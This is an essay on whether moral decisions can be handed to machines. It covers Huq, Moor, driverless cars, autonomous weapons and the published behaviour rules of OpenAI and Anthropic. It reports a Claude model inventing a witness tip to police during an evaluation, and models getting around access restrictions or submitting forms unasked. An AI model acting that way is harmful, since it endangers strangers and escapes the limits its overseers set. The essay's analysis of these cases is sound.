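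Huq takes the second ground most seriously. His example is Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. Huq asks what would happen if everyone in her position could demand a human review. Some applicants whom the machine had rightly refused would also appeal, and the reviewer would have to tell them from those wrongly refused. The people most likely to appeal might be those with the most money or knowledge, whatever the merits of their claims.

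The same problem arises when a nurse overrides a more accurate program, and Huq has evidence that it arises in courts. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm, would no longer bind judges. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Studies also found that probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding them.

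Huq also doubts that human decisions are always more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger look over her failings for a few minutes and perhaps take a dislike to her. Where machines are suitable, he would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that uses sound data and meets proper standards.

Huq's case is strong for housing checks and bail, but he doesn't extend it to the robot judge. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, at least "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". This objection is about ability, and Stephan supposes that the robot reasons superbly, so Huq would need a different reason to reject it as a judge. The obvious candidate is that the law has a moral claim on citizens only if they take part in it as equals. He admits in a footnote that he may have no complete response to this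 idea, and says only that he doesn't find it compelling. Estlund and Danaher do find something like it compelling, so the main disagreement is about what makes a state legitimate, not how well machines perform.

Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people decide where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes. Judged by results, this was a serious mistake. But it is hard to call the residents' distrust unreasonable, because officials had recently assured them that their poisoned water was safe. A program that left whole streets unchecked would have looked to them like another false assurance. The city might have kept the program if it had let residents help decide how to use it.

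Legal scholars still disagree about the right to a human decision. Shany (2023) argues for it by examining how earlier human rights won recognition, which took broad political support as well as moral argument. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that it "has failed on all counts", whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity. He would rather involve people before, after and above automated decisions than put someone inside each one.

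### Judges, juries, central banks and lotteries

Democracies already let many unelected people decide for others. US presidents nominate federal judges, who serve for life. Central bankers can put thousands of people out of work by raising interest rates, based on models that few voters could follow. Jurors are strangers picked at random, and they usually give no reasons. During the Vietnam War, the United States even used a random draw of birthdays, rather than anyone's judgement, to choose which young men to conscript.

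If legitimacy required that everyone affected take part in a decision and understand it, none of these arrangements would be legitimate. Danaher could accept part of this conclusion, since he regards deference to experts as a compromise that people should end if they can. More plausibly, the arrangements are legitimate because of how they came about and how they can end. A parliament can change its central bank's mandate, and a jury disbands after the trial. The draft lottery had authority because Congress had provided for conscription and could abolish it. Estlund doesn't think a coin toss could justify laws in general, but an elected body can have good reasons to settle particular matters by chance.

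A legislature could authorise a machine in the same way. Suppose a parliament lets a program decide claims for help with heating bills. The government publishes the rules and the test results, claimants can appeal to a tribunal, and the law expires after three years unless parliament renews it. The program decides most claims without a human, but its authority comes from the vote of the claimants' representatives, who can change their minds. This is true even if they chose the program for its accuracy.

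The appeals would matter even if Huq is right that they add some errors, because they let claimants challenge the rule as well as the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to general regulation.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI on disputed claims for unemployment benefit, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The program recommends a decision, and a human referee reviews and signs it. Every claimant formally gets a human decision, but the referee may not be able to weigh much of the evidence in five minutes. An openly automated system with a proper appeal could give claimants more control over the outcome.

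The Supreme Court is a much worse place to try this. When the Court rules on what the Constitution means, Congress can't reverse it by passing an ordinary law. The public influences the Court slowly, as justices die or retire and new politicians choose their successors. A robot justice might never do either, so with the usual life tenure it could still be ruling on voters' lives three centuries after their ancestors appointed it. Stephan is therefore right to keep a robot off the Court, but more because of how the Court works than because the justice would be a robot. A human judge who could live for a thousand years would be nearly as bad. A fixed term would remove much of the difficulty in both cases.

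Legitimacy, then, seems to depend more on human authorisation and a real power to revoke it than on a human making each decision. Parliament could hardly use that power if no trained judges remained to take over, or if its only reports on the program came from the program itself. At least one decision, whether to renew the program's mandate, must also stay with parliament, because delegating it would mean giving up control of the program. And if people voted once to hand over all their lawmaking, that vote would hardly make them self-governing, let alone the children born too late to take part.

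There may also be decisions that citizens should make about one another in person. Jurors live under the same law as the defendant and could one day be on trial themselves, so she has a reason to want them even if a machine would weigh the evidence better. But the same reason favours jurors over a professional judge, and most cases never reach a jury. Few people would want a jury to decide whether a pensioner qualifies for help with his heating.

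## Can people hand moral decisions to machines in advance?

A parliament can let a program decide claims for heating help while keeping the power to stop it. The parliament is then neither taking the program's advice nor deciding the claims itself. Stephan's essay leaves little room for this arrangement. He contrasts a machine that advises a human being with one that takes the human's place, but people constantly let others decide things for them within limits.

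### Delegation and abdication

Delegating means giving someone the power to decide within set limits, while keeping the right to change or withdraw that power. A mother delegates when she hires a babysitter for the evening. She wants the children safe and in bed by eight, but the babysitter decides whether a crying four-year-old gets a second story. The mother will ask how it went, and she can come home early or hire someone else next time. If she left for a year without giving anyone her number, she would be abdicating rather than delegating.

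A person who delegates a decision sets the aims, can review the results, and can take the power back. People can gradually lose all three without choosing to give them up. For example, an investor who lets a broker manage her savings and doesn't open the broker's statements for ten years may no longer understand them well enough to object.

A harder case is a woman who appoints her son to make her medical decisions if she loses the capacity to make them herself. Once she has severe dementia, she cannot review his decisions or dismiss him. Still, it would be unfair to say she has abdicated, because she chose him while she was able to, and a court can remove him if he abuses the role. Evidently, someone else can hold the power of review on a person's behalf. This matters for machines because the people who live with a machine's decisions often cannot switch it off themselves.

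A delegate doesn't need authority of its own, so Stephan could accept delegation and still hold that all authority belongs to humans. But he would have to give up the claim that humans must make every moral decision. Who is to blame when a delegate makes a mistake is a separate question.

### Moor on what computers should never decide

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, considered how far such delegation could go. He began with the objection that computers don't decide anything. In a narrow sense, deciding is just selecting, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it includes finding and weighing the options. A sceptic might say that computers decide only in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does.

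Moor's counterexample is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach with a formula that weighted different arrangements of the pieces. It learned which weights worked by playing many games, some against itself. It played poorly at first but eventually beat a champion. A human player could use the same formula, though much more slowly, and nobody would deny that she was making decisions. Moor also didn't think a decision had to be conscious, since people make complicated decisions while driving in heavy traffic and thinking about something else.

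The sceptic can still say that people make the decisions and use computers to do it. Moor replies that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many Americans may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election. In a sense the voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Stephan also separates skill from authority, but Moor draws the opposite conclusion, that if the power comes from outside its holder, people can give some of it to a machine.

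Moor thought the only honest way to judge machines' ability was to look at the evidence. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought significant further progress extremely unlikely, and Moor thought nobody knew which view was right.

What counts as evidence of competence depends on the decision. Someone who regularly picks winning horses is good at it, even if he can't explain his choices. Moor calls this deciding under clear standards. A professor's grading falls under fuzzy standards, because there may be no agreed list of correct grades, so we assess her by reading her reasons for particular grades. Moor thought computers could pass this sort of test too. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using more than 200 rules and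 could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

This helps with decisions like whether to tell a dying patient the truth, where a program's score depends on who marks it. Moor would have the markers read the program's reasons instead. But people who disagree about honesty will often disagree about which reasons are good. And MYCIN drew its explanations from the rules it had used, whereas a language model can write an excellent justification that had no part in producing its answer. Moor said that studying a computer's inner workings isn't essential if it performs well enough, but he thought it useful where the machine can't justify itself, an exception that now looks more important than he suggested.

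Moor used the same approach against Weizenbaum, who thought computers would always be outsiders to human affairs. A doctor from abroad may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone born there, and a computer that never has an infection may store a lot of knowledge about curing them. There might be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide, but both incompetence and competence have to be shown. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer only listed the fifth with the least seniority. He argues that "the computer says so" should not count as a reason until someone has tested the computer rigorously.

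Competence alone doesn't determine which decisions computers should be allowed to make. Moor considers three maxims and finds each plausible but unsatisfactory as a general rule.

A rule that computers should never make decisions humans want to make would be too broad. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would annoy them without helping. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives than doctors' did, the doctors' wish to make the diagnoses themselves would be a weak reason to let them.

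Another proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor answers that it might be worth accepting slightly worse decisions from computers to spare people very boring or dangerous jobs, such as some factory work and long space journeys.

He finds the last maxim, that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override, the most reasonable. But he imagines a counterexample in which computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and accidents rise sharply whenever people override them. There would then be a strong moral case for making it impossible, at least in practice, for people to interfere.

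Moor thinks people should use computers to make decisions only when this serves human goals better than the alternatives. But he thinks humans alone should decide what their basic goals and values are, such as human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth, and how to rank them. People judge every other decision by these goals and values, so if a computer changed them, for instance by promoting computers' welfare at the expense of humans', people would have no standard left for judging the computer.

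Moor thought this reservation would limit computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. That is doubtful, since he also reserves the ranking of goals, and questions of ranking come up constantly. A hospital program may have to weigh three more months of life against three months of pain. A housing program has to compare a family in a damp flat with a man who sleeps in his car. Reserving these comparisons for people would keep a large share of ordinary moral decisions from computers, while reserving only the general statement that both life and comfort matter would leave the difficult part to the machine.

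His rejection of the last maxim is also compatible with the idea that someone who delegates can take the power back, because the person using the machine need not be the one who can override it. A transport ministry can take the cars off the road if they start crashing, even though a passenger can't seize the wheel. Moor needs somebody to have that power. He holds that computers which aren't persons can't be morally responsible for their decisions, so people have a continuing duty to ask how a computer's competence has been demonstrated and why it should decide instead of a human being. Asking would achieve little if nobody could act on the answer. He feared that economic pressure would stop people from asking.

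### A car with half a second

A driverless car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second. If a pedestrian steps out in front of it, the car can't usefully advise its passenger. Restricting machines to advice in such cases would rule out driverless cars.

A human driver in an emergency would brake or swerve by reflex because she wouldn't have time to deliberate, and most people would hesitate to call that a moral decision. The engineers who design a self-driving car have years to think about how it should respond, so they can't excuse their choice as a reflex.

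Engineers could design a self-driving car to estimate the risks of each manoeuvre and choose the one with the lowest total. Say the car estimates a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian if it brakes in its lane, and a 10 per cent chance of injuring a cyclist and a 15 per cent chance of injuring its passenger if it swerves. If every injury counts the same, braking scores 30 and swerving scores 25, so the car swerves. If the engineers have made injuries to passengers count double, swerving scores 40 (10 + 2 × 15), so the car brakes.

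The engineers have never heard of this pedestrian, but whether the car swerves to avoid her depends on the weights they chose. It depends as much on the car's estimate of the risk to the cyclist. Nobody fixed that estimate beforehand, so the engineers did not settle the moral decision by choosing the weights. With equal weights, if the car had put that risk at 20 per cent, swerving would have scored 35 and the car would have braked.

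How much the designers decide therefore depends on the design. If they program the car always to brake and never to swerve, they have decided nearly everything, and the car only has to detect that something is in the way. If they give the car weights, they decide how much each person's safety counts and leave the car to apply this to the people it meets. If the car learns from millions of recordings of human driving, there may be no weights that anyone chose. The company is then like a driving examiner who checks that a learner is safe and passes him. She is responsible for passing him, but she does not make his decisions at every junction afterwards.

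Deciding in advance also turns an individual reaction into a policy. A driver who swerves away from a child and hits an old man has done something terrible in a panic, but a law requiring every car to spare the child would be a policy of sacrificing the old, who could reasonably call it discrimination. Some people suggest choosing at random in such cases, though others think this would fail to take either life seriously. Most real choices are less dramatic and easier to hide. For example, a car that keeps well away from lorries, and so passes closer to bicycles, shifts risk from its passenger to cyclists, though its engineers may have thought of this only as lane positioning.

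Still, a driverless car can meet the conditions for delegation fairly well. A legislature can set and publish its aims, investigators can study crashes, and a regulator can order a recall. A pedestrian cannot control the car herself, but she has little control over human drivers either.

### A weapon that selects its own targets

Military writers classify weapons by how much control a person has over an attack. A person may have to approve each attack, may be able to watch the weapon and stop it, or may have no way to intervene after launch. Watching may be a weak safeguard, because the person may have only seconds to react and may know nothing about the target except what the weapon's sensors show.

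How well an officer can predict what an automatic weapon will do depends on what it is allowed to attack. A gun on a warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles has to act faster than its crew could. It fires only at missiles near the ship, and the crew can turn it off, so the officer who switches it on knows pretty well what she is authorising. But an officer who sends an aircraft to search a city for enemy fighters for a week can't know at launch whom it will find days later.

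A commander might program a weapon on Monday to target anyone who carries a rifle and isn't wearing her army's uniform. But some of these people will be surrendering, some will be wounded, and one may be a farmer guarding his goats. The law of armed conflict also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that depends on whether a school bus has just stopped next to the target. If the weapon finds its target on Thursday, the commander can't have weighed the harm to the people on that bus when she programmed it, so either someone weighs it on Thursday, the weapon does, or nobody does.

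The commander can still review what the aircraft did and refuse to launch it again, which protects other farmers but comes too late for the one it killed. A driverless car's mistakes can also be fatal, so irreversible harm can't be the only difference between the two cases. The car isn't meant to hurt anyone, and the people it endangers usually belong to a public that gains from safer roads and can press its government to change the rules. The farmer has no such relationship with the foreign army, whether or not its aircraft have human pilots, though a pilot could at least see the goats and hold fire.

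Governments disagree about how much of this to forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area and duration, which could still allow the warship's gun. United States policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a human to approve each target.

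States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so a few countries can hold up a treaty that most want. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three opposed. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. States had not agreed on one by the end of 2025, and the expert group in Geneva was due to report to a review conference in 2026.

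Elke Schwarz, in her essay for Ethics & International Affairs, would prefer to ask whether present practice is "likely to propel us into a more violent future". This worry would remain even if every commander delegated within clear limits, reviewed every attack and could switch the system off, because armies that can attack faster and at less risk to themselves might still fight more often.

### Refusing, and acting unasked

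Autonomous cars and weapons have fairly definite jobs, but people give AI agents much vaguer ones. An agent can decide a moral question that nobody thought to give it, either by refusing a request or by doing something nobody requested.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a letter frightening an elderly tenant into leaving, and it refuses. If it adds that the letter would be cruel, he can reject that opinion, but he can't overrule the refusal. The refusal only denies him the chatbot's help, though. He can still write the letter himself, just as he could if a secretary had refused to type it. Refusals become more like commands when people have no alternative. If a government let people apply for housing only through a chatbot, the chatbot's refusal to submit a form could leave someone homeless.

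Helping can settle a moral question too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants its models to write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. That respects the user's right to decide, but OpenAI has also decided in advance that its models should help everyone who asks for such a plan.

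Unrequested actions are usually more worrying, because they can affect people who have never used the system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several by the company's Claude models. In one, a model sent the police a false tip about a murder.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not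 rule out submitting forms. The tip, dated 18 July, was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it.

This choice might have wronged someone, such as the victim's family or a man who happened to live on that street. No human made it, and the model wasn't advising anyone. It was a very poor example of delegation. Anthropic had let the model choose its own aims, within a list of prohibitions with a gap in it. Review came so late that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic eventually took the power back by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

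Every list of instructions has gaps, so people who delegate rely on the delegate's sense of what they would obviously forbid. An office temp with the original instructions would have known not to invent a witness statement, although nobody had mentioned it. Adding "submit no forms" to the list would close only one gap. In Moor's terms, the model had shown that it wasn't competent for such a loosely defined task.

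A longer list also wouldn't have prevented some of the other incidents Anthropic found. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, Anderson (2026) mentions a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. In other cases, models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In these cases the model got past an existing limit, which is a worse sign for delegation than a gap in the list. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effects.

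The tip was false, but some people might want an agent to contact the police when it sees evidence of a real crime. According to an article published by the technology company O'Reilly, however, false positives would rise sharply and harm people whose curiosity or unusual ideas looked criminal to a model. For example, suppose one conversation in 100,000 reveals a serious crime, and a model recognises 99 per cent of these but also wrongly suspects one innocent conversation in a thousand. In ten million conversations, it would correctly report 99 criminals and wrongly report about 10,000 innocent people. A human accountant who discovers a fraud may also be mistaken, but she sees far fewer cases and can spend a week checking before making an accusation that could ruin someone's life.

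### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and both have had to decide how far a model should act on its own moral judgement.

OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In an earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rules that nobody can override are mostly prohibitions, and a model should default to doing nothing if two of them conflict.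 Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

The new version is more explicit about judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it decides for itself what people really want or what society should choose in future. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it shouldn't act on that prediction as though he had already changed his mind. According to Mowshowitz, the models must also support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and flag any disagreement with a decision.

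OpenAI's position is close to Moor's view that people should decide the basic values. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It argues that greater intelligence isn't enough to determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make. It says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be adjudicating morality "at a very broad level". OpenAI can't avoid this entirely, because it has to choose which prohibitions no user may override. But a short list of prohibitions leaves more decisions to users than a general instruction to do good would.

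Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic mostly tries to give Claude good values and explain its reasons, and it wants Claude to use judgement where a rule would fit badly. Claude may refuse to help with something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, even if Anthropic asks.

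Despite Claude's moral independence, Anthropic tells it that, for now, not undermining human oversight takes priority over its other ethical judgements, even when it thinks a correction is wrong. This is because training is imperfect and might leave Claude with mistaken values that nobody, including Claude, has noticed. Claude can object and decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic also wants it to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't yet trust its judgement enough.

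| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Rules and a chain of command | Character and judgement, with a few fixed prohibitions |
| May the model refuse? | Yes, mainly where a higher-ranking rule requires it | Yes, including on grounds of conscience |
| May it resist correction or shutdown? | No | No |

The two companies differ about where a model's moral views should come from, but both protect people's ability to take back the power they delegate, because a model that resists dismissal is no longer acting as a delegate. This means a model might be right and still have to give way, which Anthropic openly accepts. That is easier to accept while nobody can tell a model with good values from one that only appears to have them, and Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

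Both also treat declining to act as safer than acting, which is usually sensible. A user who is wrongly refused can normally try elsewhere, while a stranger harmed by a mistaken action may never learn what happened. But the rule suits a chatbot better than an agent in the middle of a job, where stopping can itself do harm, as it could if the agent were controlling a patient's morphine pump.

Users have less control in these arrangements than the word "delegation" suggests. The landlord chooses the task, but he didn't set the boundaries and can't take away the model's power to refuse him; he can only switch to a different provider. The company keeps the most power to review and retrain the model, so it does most of the delegating and the landlord only some.

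Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because no training can cover every situation. One of its new rules, which would have been relevant in Philadelphia, is that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise. The police form was real, although the task was a test. But a model would still need some judgement to see that inventing a witness to a murder is worse than signing up for a newsletter under a made-up name.

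## Can a machine give moral advice?

Stephan thinks a robot should never judge a case but could advise the judge, and many people who disagree with him about the judging would agree about the advice. But it is unclear whether anyone can pass on a moral view the way a mechanic passes on a diagnosis. Some philosophers also argue that a machine cannot take responsibility for what it tells people, which would make it a poor adviser for much the same reason it would make a poor judge.

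### Moral beliefs at second hand

A driver whose engine is knocking can take a mechanic's word for what is wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether it is all right to eat meat, asks a friend and believes the answer. He could trust the friend about whether animals suffer, and he could listen to the friend's reasons and judge them for himself. But it seems odd for him to believe that eating meat is wrong only because the friend says so. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony".

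*Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2012) replaces the friend with an imaginary Google phone app that answers moral questions. Nobody minds relying on Google Maps to get around New York, but Howell thinks there would be something wrong with a person who just believed the moral app's answers, even if everyone knew it was reliable.

On Howell's definition, people defer only while their belief depends on someone else's opinion. If the friend's remark makes the meat-eater think about how farmers keep hens, and he then sees for himself what is wrong with it, he is no longer deferring. Howell also thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. A man who believes that he shouldn't lie and that he should honour his parents might ask his priest whether to lie if they ask him whether they were good parents. Here the priest acts as a kind of calculator, applying values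 the man already holds. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, but much less so than getting the values themselves from the priest.

Part of the oddness of deferring to others on moral questions is surely that moral experts are hard to identify, because people disagree so much about morality, but Howell and Hills both think this leaves something out. Howell points out that a man with amnesia should accept his own earlier belief about his wife's name. But it would be strange for him to start believing again that abortion is wrong just because he learned he used to think so, even if he had no reason to distrust his former self. Hills adds that doubts about other people's reliability apply equally to oneself, whereas someone who won't take a friend's word on a moral question usually thinks it is important to make up his own mind.

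*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it is deference to an equal. If so, the suspicion should disappear when the adviser is a machine that makes better moral judgments than people. The Google Morals example counts against this, since the app judges better than its users and relying on it still seems odd. Lewis (2020) examines several attempts to explain the oddness by a feature that some non-moral deference also has, and argues that none explains every troubling case.

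### What a borrowed belief lacks

Hills's own explanation is that people can get moral knowledge from a friend's word, but usually not moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person must be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Someone who has only been told that it is wrong to eat beef won't know whether it is wrong to eat oysters. These abilities take practice, so an adviser can't teach them just by stating a conclusion.

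Hills also connects understanding with doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because it is in his interest. Hills imagines another who does it only because someone told him it was right. This second shopkeeper isn't selfish, but he is responding to what he was told rather than to whatever makes cheating wrong. Howell disagrees, arguing that once a person has learned from her priest that lying is wrong, she may tell the truth because lying is wrong and not because the priest said so.

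Howell doubts that understanding is the whole answer. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel looks up the basic judgements on Google Morals and reasons well from them. Howell also imagines Ursula, who can't explain much but reliably does the right thing and has the feelings that go with it. He finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks, although Urkel understands more. In his view, a good person's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, and a belief that comes from an app may have no connection with the rest. Someone may believe an expert who says Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still be bored by it. Similarly, a person could believe on good authority that suffering is bad and not care about it.

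Hills replies that people who see for themselves that they ought to help the needy don't always care much either, and that trusting someone reliable can be the first step towards better judgement. This seems right, and it means neither explanation gives people a reason to refuse moral advice. Both identify a fault in the person who needs to defer, but neither is much of an objection to her deferring when she needs to. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising any but the most blatant kind. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even though he couldn't see it himself. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, makes the related point that relying on someone's word may be less than ideal without being bad. If Peter had ignored the women, he would have understood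 sexism no better and would also have been wrong about the men.

### Deferring to avoid doing wrong

David Enoch gives a stronger defence of deferring in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. Someone who knows that another person judges better may therefore be morally required to defer, and may even deserve admiration for it. Suppose a manager gets questions about fair dismissal wrong three times in ten, and a colleague gets them wrong once in ten. If she insists on her own view, she triples the risk that someone will lose his job unjustly, and knowing that she decided for herself will not comfort him.

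Enoch accepts that deference still seems fishy, and attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgements. We expect a decent manager who has dismissed someone unfairly to feel bad about what she did to him. If she only has a colleague's word that it was unfair, she may feel bad only about having done something wrong, whatever it was. Enoch also says that people are uneasy about any opaque evidence on moral questions. Another person's word is one example, and a machine's unexplained verdict would be another.

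Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless, but thinks it matters how long the deference lasts. If someone learns from a friend how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, nobody will mind if the friend's word is still his only evidence twenty years later. But if the friend told him that it would be wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction, it would be disappointing for the friend's word to still be his only reason for thinking so after twenty years. Knutzen concludes that how people first get a moral belief matters much less than what they later base it on. He allows exceptions for people who lack the ability to reflect, or who have more important things to do.

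This is a sensible compromise between Hills and Enoch. The manager can follow her colleague's advice if she has to decide by noon, as long as she tries to understand it later. She can only do that if the adviser can give her reasons, and at least one well-known machine gave none. In 2021 researchers led by Liwei Jiang at the University of Washington presented Delphi, a program that gave brief verdicts such as "It's wrong" on any action a user typed in. It had learned from millions of Americans' moral judgements. According to Jim Davies in Nautilus, human raters scored its answers as 92.1 per cent accurate. But its verdict was "It's okay" for telling a Christian that God does not exist, and "It is wrong" for telling a Muslim the same thing. Without reasons, a user could not tell whether the program had found a relevant difference between the two cases or had only learned a prejudice. The researchers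 said Delphi was not intended to give people moral advice.

### Three designs and one dilemma

Philosophers have proposed more helpful artificial moral advisers, which are AI systems that help people with moral questions. We can compare the main designs by applying them to a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the German occupation of France, a student whose brother the Germans had killed in 1940 asked Sartre for advice. The student wanted to go to England and join the Free French, but he lived with his mother, who had nobody else to live for. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) compares people who consult a moral adviser to this student.

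*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025) describes a system, proposed by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, that would constantly monitor a person's body, state of mind and surroundings. It could warn users about biases in their decision-making or suggest what to do. If the student started packing at three in the morning after rereading his brother's letters, the system could point out that he had hardly slept for two days and that exhaustion might be affecting his judgement. It could do this without any view about the war. He might be wise to go to bed, but he would still face the same dilemma after sleeping.

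Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would address the dilemma itself. The user would tell it his moral principles, and it would gather the relevant facts and work out what those principles require. According to Liu and colleagues, it would favour nobody unless instructed to, have no emotions, and give the same advice whenever the facts and principles were the same. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles then you ought to do x". Moral experts would also set limits, for example to stop it from recommending killing or theft.

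This adviser does the same job as Howell's priest, so it invites the kind of deference Howell finds less troubling. But the student already knows that he values both his mother and the fight against the invaders, and he wants to know which should come first. Savulescu and Maslen suggested that users rank or weight a list of values, so suppose he divides ten points between these two. The adviser then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each choice would serve each value.

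| | Stay with his mother | Go to England |
|---|---|---|
| How well it serves his mother | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| How well it serves the fight | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total if he gives each value 5 points | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total if he gives his mother 4 and the fight 6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Moving one point from his mother to the fight reverses the advice. He might easily give the fight six points on the anniversary of his brother's death and five a week later. Liu and colleagues think this is a serious problem, because people don't have one stable set of values to enter into a machine. Values change with circumstances, sometimes suddenly, as they did for some people who watched the video of George Floyd's murder. Liu and colleagues also think that much of this flexibility is useful, since it helps people respond to new situations, so an adviser should not treat it as a fault to correct. The student might learn more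 from seeing both totals than from either recommendation, because he would see how much the advice depends on his feelings about his brother.

The experts' limits could cause a different problem, because the experts might settle his dilemma without knowing anything about him. If the adviser may never recommend killing, it may have to tell him not to join any army. Liu and colleagues give the similar example of a rule against all violence, which would forbid tackling an armed attacker in the street.

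Sartre remarked that a person who takes his problem to a particular priest already knows, more or less, what the priest will advise. An adviser that works from the user's own values has the same limitation. It can show him what follows from those values, but it isn't designed to tell him that they are bad.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers would have the machine ask questions instead. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) describes how this Socratic assistant would work. It would have no fixed set of values. It would supply facts, ask users what they meant by their words, point out contradictions and biases, and describe what other people did in similar situations. It might ask the student whether he would still want to go if his brother were alive, and what he expected to do once he reached England. He might discover that he mainly wanted revenge, or that his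 mother was partly an excuse for staying safe.

But he would not get a recommendation. If moral advice is a view on what someone ought to do, the Socratic assistant doesn't give any; it helps people work out their own view. Many people who ask for advice would find this maddening, as the student perhaps did when Sartre told him only that he was free and must choose.

### Being told and being shown

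Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic design because of how people learn from it. They imagine two friends, Sonja and Rahij, deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case she has to trust him, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain for herself. They call the first "deference" and the second "inspiration", and apply the same distinction to moral advisers. An authority machine, in the sense of theoretical authority, produces moral claims for people to accept, such as "you should order the vegan pizza instead of the steak". An inspiration machine helps people make up their own minds.

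Some of their reasons for preferring inspiration come from Hills and Howell. They compare taking moral advice on trust to skipping leg day at the gym. They also cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that thinking about morality is a duty to the community. She argues that people who never do it free-ride on those who do, and leave priests, parents and philosophers with nobody to notice their mistakes. This argument applies especially to machines, because millions of people may consult the same one. If they all defer to it on an issue it gets wrong, they will all make the same mistake and nobody will be in a position to object.

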